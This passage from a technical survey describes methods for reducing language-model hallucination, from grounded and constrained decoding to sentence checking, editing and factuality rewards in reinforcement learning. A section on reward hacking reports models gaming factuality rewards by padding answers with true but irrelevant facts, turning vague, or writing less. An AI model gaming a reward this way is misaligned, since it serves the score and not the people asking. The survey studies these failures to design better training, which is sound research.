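Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, also do without a separate checker. The generator computes two sets of probabilities at every step. One uses the question, the retrieved documents and the text so far, and the other leaves out the question. The program combines them as

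q(token) ∝ p_full(token)^(1−η) × p_docs(token)^η

With η = 0, this is ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. As η approaches 1, the combined probabilities approach the documents-only ones. Suppose the documents-only probabilities for Oxford, the Sorbonne and Cambridge are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the full probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as before. With η = 0.5, the combined probabilities are about 0.26, 0.57 and 0.17. The program raises η when the two sets of probabilities disagree and lowers it when the search program's relevance scores are poor.

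Shihab and colleagues report better factual accuracy and citations than ordinary retrieval on three benchmarks. But the same model produces both sets of probabilities, so if it misreads a document, both will probably be wrong. The relevance scores don't help with this, since they measure whether a passage fits the question, not whether it is true.

Other methods use no knowledge source. *Token-Guard* (2026) scores each candidate token using the generator's own internal states. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains simple classifiers, called probes, to flag invented names and dates as the model writes them. A probe can judge a name such as Oxford at once because it has clear boundaries, whereas a claim is complete only at the end of a clause or sentence. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe scored a hallucinated entity higher than a genuine one 87% of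 the time, compared with 71% for a method based on the model's uncertainty. A system can stop mid-answer when the probe flags an entity. These methods are fast because they look nothing up, but for the same reason they cannot correct a model that has confidently learned something false.

### Allowing only recorded facts

In the worked example, Oxford kept a 15% chance, which a hard constraint would reduce to zero. *ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) turns 800 million Wikidata facts into short lines of text and stores them in a *prefix tree*, in which lines that begin alike share a branch. The model reasons in ordinary prose until it writes a command to look up a fact. The program then sets the probability of any token that doesn't continue a stored line to zero. When the line is complete, the model returns to ordinary prose.

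In one example, the model starts a fact about the film director Danny Boyle and is about to write "born". No stored fact about Boyle continues that way, so the model has to choose another token. It writes "date", which leads to "date of birth" and then to the correct date. The model still chooses each token of the fact, but only from those that continue a stored one. The lookup adds 1.3% to the time it takes to write 4,000 tokens.

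The table shows Llama 3.3 70B's results per 100 questions, calculated from the precision and accuracy that Pozzi and colleagues report. "Alone" means the same prompt without the constraint, so the model wrote its supposed facts from memory. "None" covers "I don't know" and answers that ran out of space.

| Questions | ReFactX: right | Wrong | None | Alone: right | Wrong | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
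| Private data from a central bank | 42.8 | 42.8 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 61.2 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (facts in several steps) | 81.0 | 5.5 | 13.5 | 56.5 | 35.5 | 8.0 |
| Mintaka (mixed types) | 56.0 | 5.0 | 39.0 | 82.0 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| WebQSP (mostly simple) | 63.5 | 11.0 | 25.5 | 80.5 | 17.5 | 2.0 |

The constraint reduced wrong answers on all four sets. It also reduced right answers on Mintaka and WebQSP, where the model already knew most of the answers but often failed to find a stored line to support them. (Llama 3.3 also judged whether the answers were correct, which may favour its own phrasing.)

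More than two in five answers about the bank's data were wrong even though every quoted fact was genuine. The constraint does not apply to the reasoning or the final answer, and a quoted fact can be true but irrelevant, such as a line about Pierre Curie in response to a question about Marie. Counting is especially hard because the model has to write out every relevant fact and stop at the right point. The two largest models answered less than 10% of the bank's counting questions correctly. The model also has to start each line with information it already has. If the tree stores only lines that start with a film and end with its director, the model can't use a director's name to find their films.

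*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports a similar result for GCR, an earlier system that restricts a model to paths through a knowledge graph. Without the restriction, the number of correct answers hardly changed, but far fewer of them came with a path that existed in the graph. The restriction therefore mainly made GCR's reasoning traceable.

*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) takes facts from a knowledge base instead of letting the model write them. When the model is about to state a fact, it writes a marker for a relation, such as place of birth, and the name of the subject. The program pauses the model, looks up the pair and inserts the answer, and the model continues from there. This takes some training, because the model must learn when to write a marker and which relation to use. After that, a developer can change the facts in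 the knowledge base without retraining the model.

Crespin and colleagues tested this by swapping the facts about 400 entities, so that Paris, for example, might receive London's population and area. KARLA gave the new answer 96.1% of the time. The same 4-billion-parameter base model, with the new facts in its prompt instead, gave it 87.3% of the time. That fell to 77.8% for the most famous entities, where the model's memory was presumably strongest. This is good evidence that a fact inserted into the text is harder to ignore than one in the prompt.

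KARLA also answered 80.9% of questions about obscure entities, compared with 56.2% for the model with facts in its prompt. Crespin and colleagues say KARLA beats that method on biographies too, but in their results it did so at only one of four model sizes. Putting facts in the prompt worked slightly better at the other three.

The knowledge base in KARLA supplies text but does not judge it, so a badly chosen query goes undetected. The 4-billion-parameter model picked both the right subject and the right relation in 91% of queries to YAGO, a general knowledge base. If several answers fit, the program picks one at random. If none fits, the model relies on its memory. Adding a new type of relation requires more training.

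### Checking each sentence as it appears

*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Ewe, a system that checks a sentence when the generator finishes it. By then the sentence's claims are complete, and the generator has written little that depends on them. A checker extracts the claims and compares them with Google results. If a claim fails, the program stores the correct information, deletes the sentence and has the generator write it again.

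Ewe keeps the corrections and retrieved passages in a *working memory* of several units, not in the prompt, and the generator attends to each unit separately as it writes. New material replaces the oldest. The program therefore doesn't have to process the whole text again after every correction, but the method requires access to the model's internals, so it would not work with a model that a company offers only as a service.

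The table gives VeriScore results (F1) for Llama 3.1 70B on four sets of questions that call for long answers.

| Questions | Model alone | With retrieval | With Ewe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 64.3 | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| Fava | 52.0 | 56.8 | 61.0 |
| AlpacaFact | 63.8 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| Biographies | 37.1 | 43.8 | 49.7 |

Retrieval accounted for more than half of the gain on every set, and Ewe added about 1 to 6 points beyond that. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Ewe added less than 2 points on every set. Chen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model often fails to use a correction. An automatic judge rated Ewe's answers about as helpful as the plain model's, but usually preferred the plain model to the one with ordinary retrieval.

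Ewe's checker is adapted from VeriScore, which is also used to score Ewe's output, so a false sentence that passes one will tend to pass the other. To test this, Chen and colleagues asked six people to label sentences as factual or not. The labels agreed with VeriScore about as well for Ewe (a kappa of 0.65) as for ordinary retrieval (0.61). This is reassuring but rests on only 95 usable judgements.

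### Choosing among several answers

The simplest way to use a late verdict is to generate several answers and keep the best. This works with any model because it only requires generating more text. If the program generates drafts until one passes, the accepted answers follow the same distribution that guided decoding aims for. Yang and Klein mention this option, known as rejection sampling, but warn that it can be very inefficient.

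A rough calculation shows that rewriting only the sentences that fail takes far less work than rewriting the whole draft. Suppose that an eight-sentence biography makes 35 claims, as many as ChatGPT's did in 2023, and that each claim has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others. All 35 will be supported in only 2.5% of drafts, so the program needs about 40 drafts, or 320 sentences, to get one that passes. If it instead checks each sentence as it appears and rewrites only those that fail, 63% of sentences pass, at 4.4 claims per sentence, and the program writes about 13 sentences in total.

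In practice, errors are correlated across drafts. If the generator has strongly learned the false claim that Curie taught at Oxford, every draft will include it and there will be no better one to choose. Scoring drafts by their share of supported claims also favours short or padded answers, and generating more drafts gives a faulty checker more chances to pass a bad one.

### Revising the draft

The model can use a verdict to revise its draft, which keeps the good parts. In *Check your facts and try again* (2023), LLM-Augmenter turns the evaluator's feedback into a new prompt, and the model writes another response. LLM-Modulo does the same with its critics' feedback on plans. This method can be used with any model that accepts text, but the model has to be able to interpret the criticism and act on it.

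*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate editor to revise the draft, so the original generator isn't involved. A language model writes questions that cover everything in the draft. For each question, the program searches the web and keeps the most relevant four-sentence passage. With a second prompt, the model checks whether the draft and the passage imply the same answer. If they don't, the model uses a third prompt to make the smallest change that would bring the draft into agreement with the passage. In one example, the draft gives 45 minutes as the interval at which airflow switches between the nostrils. The program finds an article that gives two hours, and changes only the interval.

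The program searches with questions because searching for a claim tends to find pages that repeat the claim. For example, one draft said that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence found an article with the same claim, but searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina.

Gao and colleagues measured how much of the text the evidence supported and how much of the original survived. In answers that the language model PaLM wrote to factual questions, RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35% to 43%, with a preservation score of 83 out of 100. EFEC, an earlier editor, reached 48% but scored only 10 on preservation, often because it cut the passage down to one sentence. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, they still preserved 88%. Light editing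 can therefore achieve much more support than RARR did.

Some of its mistakes would affect any editor of this kind:

- It usually keeps a claim when it finds no evidence. In the Curie sentence, it would change Oxford to Paris but leave the coffee.
- It can follow irrelevant evidence. A page advertised reruns of *In the Heat of the Night* on the channel MeTV, so RARR changed the original broadcaster from NBC, which was correct, to MeTV.
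- It does not update what follows from a correction. One draft argued that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so can count to five on one hand. RARR changed the number to four and left the conclusion alone.

The last mistake shows the main disadvantage of a late verdict. Ewe would have checked the sentence about the fingers before the generator drew any conclusion from it.

### Telling bad evidence from bad writing

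When a draft and a passage disagree, either one may need to change, as the MeTV error shows. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) trains a small verifier to decide which. The verifier reads the question, the retrieved passage and the answer, and chooses one of three verdicts: the passage does not help with the question, the answer does not reflect the passage, or neither problem applies. After the first verdict, the program retrieves another passage. After the second, it keeps the passage and generates another answer. The program repeats this for up to three rounds and withholds the answer if a problem remains.

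Baek and colleagues created the training labels automatically. A passage that lacks the correct answer counts as a retrieval error, and an answer that shares no words with a good passage counts as a writing error. These tests are crude, since a passage can contain the right name without supporting the answer. Even so, the verifier, with only 250 million parameters, chose the right verdict 78% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. ChatGPT, without special training for the task, was right 66% of the time. The most common problem was a bad passage, which a checker would miss if it only compared the answer with the passage.

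On the same set of questions, a 3-billion-parameter generator with retrieval was 16.9% accurate without the verifier and 63.2% accurate with it. The second figure excludes answers that the verifier withheld, so the two aren't directly comparable. Some of the improvement comes from new passages and new answers, and some from no longer attempting the hardest questions, but the figures don't show how much each contributes.

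### Withholding the answer

Like RARR's editing, blocking requires no further output from the generator. The program can replace the whole answer with "I don't know" or delete only the claims that failed. Deleting claims keeps more of the text, but it can make the answer misleading if a deleted claim qualified another one, or leave a conclusion without its reason.

Withholding answers is worthwhile if a wrong answer would do enough harm. In the ReFactX results on Mintaka, the constrained model got 56 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong, while the model alone got 82 right and 16 wrong. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, their net values are 56 − 5c and 82 − 16c. The constrained model's value is higher only if *c* is greater than 26/11, or about 2.4. The constraint would therefore make sense for looking up a drug dose but not for playing a quiz.

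## What happens when the verdict is used as a training reward?

Filtering and revising leave the generator unchanged, so it needs the evaluator again for every new answer. Developers can also use the verdicts to train the generator. The generator answers thousands of practice prompts, the evaluator turns its verdict on each answer into a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Afterwards the generator can work without the evaluator or the source. A reward is only a number, so it can't convey that Curie taught in Paris. Training on rewards mostly changes which claims the generator makes.

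### Balancing reward against drift

A generator trained on reward alone may find odd answers that score well, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training then looks for the generator π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the generator's answer, *r* is the reward and π₀ is the original model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers that π writes. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as π writes more answers that the original would rarely write. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

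This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

As in guided decoding, each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor from the evaluator. If passing answers get a reward of 1, failing answers get 0, and β is 0.001, the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger for passing answers than for failing ones. Failing answers are left with almost no probability, and passing answers keep their original proportions to each other.

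Suppose that right answers and "I don't know" both pass. On an easy question, the original model answers correctly 90% of the time, answers incorrectly 9% and abstains 1%, so the ideal generator would be right 99% of the time. On a hard question, the original model answers correctly 5% of the time, answers incorrectly 90% and abstains 5%, so the ideal generator would abstain half the time. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the example shows how a generator can learn to abstain mainly where it would have been wrong.

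In practice, most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The generator writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the program scores each one relative to the rest:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer then scores +1.73 and each of the others scores −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the passing answers and lowers it in the others, within a limit on the size of each step. A lone passing answer scores +2.65, so training strongly reinforces a single "I don't know" among seven wrong answers. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the group provides no training signal.

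### One contradiction fails the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) propose a pass-or-fail reward of this type in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They call it Binary RAR, for "binary retrieval-augmented reward". They took real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and kept those that called for facts. For each prompt, they searched Google using an existing answer as the query and saved up to ten web pages. They discarded prompts with fewer than three pages.

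During training, a keyword search picks the eight saved passages that best match the generator's answer. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, looks for contradictions between the passages and the answer, reading them all at once instead of splitting the answer into claims. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradictions and 1 if it finds none.

The Curie sentence would get 0 because of the claim about Oxford. Without that claim it would get 1, even though the source doesn't mention coffee. Binary RAR therefore combines the all-or-nothing rule with the lenient standard for each claim, so it doesn't penalize the generator for unrecorded details. The tests count every unsupported claim as a hallucination, so they can detect these details.

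The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Long-form hallucination is the share of unsupported claims in biographies and descriptions of other real-world subjects. Short-form hallucination is the share of questions answered wrongly when the prompt allows "I don't know". AlpacaEval measures how often a language model acting as judge prefers the tested model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. The last column averages ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

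| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitating the most factual of eight answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by factuality | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward from a judge without sources | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore as the reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
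| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR reduced hallucination the most and barely affected the other scores. Hallucination fell by similar amounts in the smaller Qwen3-4B, from 66.2% to 37.7% on long answers and from 68.7% to 41.9% on short ones.

On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The generator therefore dropped about three quarters of its false claims. These results are the best evidence that it didn't simply learn to say less or to fill its answers with unrecorded details. Still, more than a third of the remaining claims were unsupported.

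The short answers changed mainly in how often the model abstained. The table below gives results per 100 questions, calculated from the reported rates. PopQA asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Questions | Before: right | Wrong | Abstained | After: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
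| GPQA | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

After training, the generator gave about 2 fewer right answers and 44 fewer wrong ones on PopQA, which is a worthwhile trade for almost any use. On GPQA, it gave about 5 fewer right answers and 22 fewer wrong ones. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so training had not erased the generator's knowledge.

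The judge without sources rated overall quality from 0 to 10, and training on its ratings made long answers less accurate. In one example, Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected a factual error in an answer, and the judge's rating rose by only 0.1. Training on such ratings rewards a generator more for adding detail than for being accurate.

The comparison with VeriScore is harder to interpret. Chen, Asai and colleagues planned to stop training once any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, and they stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps, compared with about 2,000 for the others. But the VeriScore model they report had lost 23% on AlpacaEval. A version from earlier in training might have kept more of its quality but reduced hallucination less.

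### Ways to raise the reward without better answers

The loss on AlpacaEval is a sign of *reward hacking*, in which the generator raises its reward in ways that don't serve the reward's purpose. Factuality rewards are vulnerable to this because they score the accuracy of the claims in an answer, regardless of whether anyone wanted those claims.

One way a model can game the reward is to write facts that are true but irrelevant. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe an early version of their model's answer to the question of who Leon Wildes is. The model identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

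A generator can also become vague. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that their VeriScore-trained model tended to write broad, trivially true statements, while their Binary RAR model gave specific, well-organised details. A judge is less likely to reject "Curie made important contributions to science" than a sentence naming the elements she discovered.

The simplest way to earn more reward is to write less, especially when the reward is all-or-nothing. In the rejection-sampling example, each claim had a 90% chance of passing, and only 2.5% of 35-claim biographies passed. With the same chance per claim, 81% of two-claim summaries would pass. Suppose the original model writes such summaries 1% of the time and biographies otherwise. Summaries would then make up about a quarter of its passing answers, roughly 25 times their original share.

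Something like this happened when Chen, Asai and colleagues varied the drift penalty. With β at 0.001, the generator wrote very short, uninformative answers and did worse on AlpacaEval. With β at 0.003, its answers stayed informative. They don't state which model they used for this test, but it was probably Qwen3-4B, because they chose 0.003 for that model, while the 8-billion-parameter model trained successfully at 0.001. The right penalty seems to depend on the model, so developers would have to tune it for each one.

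Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried three variations on the reward, and all of them hurt general quality:

- Passing an answer if at least half its claims were supported left the reward sensitive to style.
- Rewarding the share of claims that the sources did not contradict led to correct but less relevant statements.
- Asking the same checker for a factuality rating from 0 to 10 led the generator to exploit the checker's preference for certain styles.

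They conclude that the reward must be binary and judge the answer as a whole. The rating experiment supports the first part well, since it used the same checker and changed little except the scale. The evidence for the second part is weaker. The rule tested passes an answer with half its claims unsupported, so it is much looser than Binary RAR, and this experiment did not test a strict all-or-nothing rule on separate claims.

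### Can a graded reward work?

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, take a different approach. Their work first appeared in 2025, at about the same time as Binary RAR. They keep a graded reward and add terms to block the hacks:

r = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

*T* is the number of claims that VeriScore finds in the answer, and *F* is how many of those it finds supported. *R* is 1 if a language model picks the answer over the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The reward's three terms measure precision, detail and relevance. Malformed answers get a reward of −1.

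The "+ 1" prevents division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers, because it works like one extra false claim in every response. With the precision term alone, the full Curie sentence scores 3/6, or 1/2. Deleting the claims about Oxford and coffee raises the score to 3/4. If only the birthplace remains, the score drops back to 1/2, although that answer contains no errors.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate its own most factual answers, then trained it further with the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

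| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

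Rewarding precision and detail gave the highest precision but the worst answers, because the generator filled its responses with correct general statements that were irrelevant. Adding relevance to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and brought the win rate back above 50%. The paper's main model uses this version, with the weight on detail set to zero. DPO on answers ranked by VeriScore reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

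Chen, Asai and colleagues find that a VeriScore reward damages answers, but they describe that reward without any relevance term. In the Meta experiment, training with a VeriScore reward and a relevance term succeeded, while rewarding precision alone lowered quality. The papers therefore agree on the problem but use different remedies. The relevance term compares the quality of each answer with that of the original model's answer, while the drift penalty compares the two models' probabilities, so both tie the generator to the original model.

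The way rewards are scaled may also matter. GRPO usually subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If four answers score 0.70, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.74, the best gets +1.41 and the worst −1.41, almost as strong a push as if one were right and the other wrong. A mistake by the checker can easily produce a gap of 0.04. The Meta team subtracts the mean without dividing, so the same answers get +0.02 and −0.02. Chen, Asai and colleagues divided, which could have made their graded rewards look worse than they need to be.

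*Only Say What You Know* reports a fresh run of both methods. The scores are averages of VeriScore's F1@K over five sets of questions.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards perform almost equally well on every model but, surprisingly, neither helped the two smaller Qwen models. On biographies, Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 39.9 to 40.1. In the original experiment, it more than doubled the share of claims on biographies that were correct, while keeping nearly all the correct claims. That should raise F1@K substantially. With recall fixed at 0.5, an increase in precision from 0.29 to 0.63 would raise the score from 0.37 to 0.56. The discrepancy may be due to the experiments' different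 sources and checkers, or to less tuning, which is common for baselines in a paper about another method. Even so, the large gains on Qwen3-8B need an independent replication before anyone relies on them.

### Rewarding what an answer should contain

The relevance term measures only which of two answers is better, so it does not identify what is missing. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a checklist for each question to identify missing points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each list the points that a good answer should cover, using the source document if there is one, and a third model merges the lists. The coverage score *C* is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer covers. Optional points can add at most 0.2, and only if the answer covers every required point.

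Their grounding score *G* is stricter than Binary RAR. It is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise, so the coffee claim alone would give the Curie sentence a score of 0. The table shows the results of training two small models on different combinations. "Grounded" is the percentage of answers with *G* = 1, and "writing" is the percentage of creative-writing comparisons won against a fixed model.

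| Reward | Qwen3-4B: grounded | Coverage | Writing | DeepSeek 8B: grounded | Coverage | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.4 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 20.6 | 36.4 | 4.6 |
| G | 41.2 | 33.4 | 10.8 | 51.2 | 16.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 25.8 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 49.9 | 45.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R | 27.3 | 49.9 | 29.2 | 38.2 | 46.1 | 5.8 |
| C | 9.7 | 54.6 | 37.6 | 14.9 | 52.8 | 5.6 |

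Training on *G* alone roughly doubled the share of grounded answers, but the answers covered less of what people had asked for, and creative writing got worse. The DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly in early runs that Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for very short ones. When trained on *C* alone, the generator covered more points and, on Qwen3-4B, made more than twice as many claims, but few answers were fully supported.

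Wang and colleagues favour the mixture with relevance, the only one that improved both grounding and writing on both models. They attribute the trade-off to the reward rather than the model, but the size of the trade-off differed greatly between the two models. The equal mixture kept nearly all the grounding that *G* alone achieved on the DeepSeek model, with almost three times the coverage, but lost most of the grounding gain on Qwen3-4B.

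The damage from *G* alone seems to conflict with the results for Binary RAR, which left chat quality almost intact. One likely reason is that Binary RAR fails an answer only for a contradiction, so the generator can keep harmless remarks that no source supports. Wang and colleagues also list no drift penalty among their training settings. An all-or-nothing reward is probably safe only with a restraint of this kind.

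### When a guess is worth the risk

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a right answer. A guess can therefore never get more reward than abstaining, and only the drift penalty keeps the generator answering. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) instead sets an explicit threshold for guessing. It gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the generator has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds the +1 for abstaining only if *p* is above two thirds.

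KnowRL also checks the reasoning that the generator writes before it answers. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into atomic facts and compares them with knowledge-base entries that match the question. KnowRL adds the share of supported facts, from 0 to 1, to the reward, and adds or subtracts 1 point for the format. This is meant to keep training from reinforcing invented reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

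Ren and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before and after training on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a hard test of factual recall. Wrong answers fell from 234 (78.0%) to 173 (57.7%), refusals rose from 61 to 122, and right answers stayed at 5. The model knew no more after training, but it refused 61 questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. This is useful, but the model still answered 173 questions wrongly, so it has not learned to recognise what it doesn't know.

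The next table shows how each part of the reward affected wrong answers, including on a Chinese version of the test. Every version of the reward also includes a format reward.

| Reward | Wrong, SimpleQA | Wrong, Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Supported facts in the reasoning | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| Answer | 60.7% | 41.0% |
| Answer and supported facts (KnowRL) | 57.7% | 58.3% |
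| KnowRL with −1 for abstaining | 78.7% | 84.3% |

Checking the reasoning against a knowledge base did not reduce wrong answers by itself. Adding it to the answer reward helped by 3 points in English and hurt by 17 in Chinese. Nearly all the benefit came from the answer reward and its credit for abstaining. When Ren and colleagues changed that credit to −1, a guess became worth more than abstaining at any *p* above zero, and the wrong answers returned. The fact check may still help reasoning, since the version without the answer reward had the best score on GPQA, 47.5% compared with 39.4% for format alone. But KnowRL as a whole scored 36.9% on that test, so the fact check and the answer reward do not combine well there.

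### A knowledge graph as an answer key

These rewards all depend on a language model to judge free text. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, avoid this for the main part of their reward by asking questions with a single recorded answer. A language model first builds a knowledge graph from texts on agriculture, law or medicine. The program then picks a chain of three entities and two relations, such as

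Marie Curie – born in – Warsaw – capital of – Poland

and hides one entity. A language model turns the chain into a fill-in-the-blank question, and an ordinary program compares the generator's answer with the hidden name.

The generator earns 6 points for a correct answer, up to 0.75 for the right format, and up to 1 for its reasoning. A small language model checks the reasoning against a list of yes-or-no criteria for that question, adapted from the scoring guides for American Advanced Placement exams. The reasoning point is *gated*, meaning it counts only if the answer is right.

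Yuan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with different parts of the method removed, tested it on questions from each field, and found that the gate was important.

| Training | Agriculture (SeedBench) | Law (LawBench) | Medicine (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 62.8 | 43.3 | 78.5 |
| No reasoning reward | 61.6 | 38.0 | 75.9 |
| No gate | 53.4 | 35.1 | 72.2 |
| No answer reward | 43.5 | 36.9 | 66.9 |
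| Imitating the correct answers | 41.4 | 31.0 | 54.1 |

Without the gate, the generator wrote longer and longer reasoning that satisfied the criteria but led to wrong answers. Without any answer reward, its responses grew until the computers ran out of memory at around 500 steps. Grounding rewards had the opposite effect and shortened responses. A checklist gives credit for what is present, so a generator can satisfy it by writing more, while a rule against errors is easier to satisfy by writing less.

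The full method set β to zero, so it had no drift penalty. An exact answer key is apparently much harder to hack than a judgement of free text. On general tests, the 7-billion-parameter version scored higher than the standard Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on some and slightly lower on others, including school mathematics problems (88.7 compared with 91.5).

That version averaged 78.1 in agriculture, 68.5 in law and 83.0 in medicine, compared with 74.9, 65.5 and 79.5 for the best alternative way of generating training questions. Most of the tests have fixed answers, so the scores don't show whether the model would write a more accurate essay on crop disease. The answer key can also be wrong, because a language model extracts the graph from the texts, and any mistake in the graph becomes an answer that training rewards.

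### Learning from corrected answers

A written criticism contains more information than a score, and developers can use it to prepare better examples before training. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, built an evaluator called FENCE for this purpose. They started with public collections of claims that people had labelled against documents. A larger Llama model wrote an explanation for each label, and the researchers kept the explanation only if the model's verdict matched the human label. They also added documents from Bing, Wikipedia and Google's knowledge graph.

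This training raised the 8-billion-parameter evaluator's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) from 66.4% to 74.7% on a collection of ten test sets. GPT-4 scored 75.3%.

The generator then writes several biographies of each person, and FENCE criticises every claim. For each false claim, the program tests the generator's own knowledge by asking it, without any sources, whether the claim is factual. If the generator answers "unknown", the program removes the claim. Otherwise, the generator corrects it using FENCE's criticism. For example, a claim that Curie taught at Oxford would be either removed or corrected to Paris.

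Some claims are dropped because earlier studies found that training a model to state facts it barely knows can make it hallucinate more. The model may learn to produce plausible details in general, not just the fact in the example.

FENCE scores the original and revised biographies, and the generator trains on the best ones, first by imitation and then with DPO. On 100 held-out biography prompts, the share of Llama 3 8B's facts that were correct rose from 51.0% to 65.4%. Correct facts per answer rose from 17.8 to 20.4, and errors fell from 17.2 to 10.8. An existing DPO recipe that used the generator as its own judge reached 58.5%. Replacing that judge with FENCE gave 60.9%, and adding corrections gave 64.4%. Dropping little-known facts instead of correcting them added only one more percentage point, to reach 65.4%, so the evidence for that step is weak.

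*Only Say What You Know* applies a similar idea to reasoning. VeriScore checks each step the generator writes before its answer, and a program labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to depend only on the reliable steps, without adding anything new. The generator trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer together, so that it learns to label its own steps and base its answer only on those it labels reliable.

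With this training, Qwen3-8B scored 69.1 on the five sets of questions, compared with 65.8 for Binary RAR in the same experiment. A further stage, in which a stronger model guided it token by token, raised the score to 70.6. Imitation had barely helped Qwen3-8B in the Binary RAR experiments, but there the model copied whole answers that still contained errors, whereas the examples here also mark which parts of the reasoning to distrust. But VeriScore supplies both the training labels and the final score, so some of the advantage may come from learning what VeriScore accepts.

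## How does this differ from instructing the model in the prompt?

A developer who wants accurate text about Marie Curie could skip the evaluator and write an instruction, such as "State only what the encyclopedia article supports." The instruction becomes part of the input *x*, so it changes the probability P(*y* | *x*) of every possible answer *y*. It may make the claim about Oxford much less likely. But if the generator writes the claim anyway, nothing stops it from reaching the reader. An evaluator examines *y* itself, and a program can reject *y* based on the evaluator's verdict.

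| | Instruction in the prompt | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the rule | The generator, by complying | A program outside the generator, by acting on the verdict |
| New information after writing starts | None | The verdict, often with a reason or a passage |
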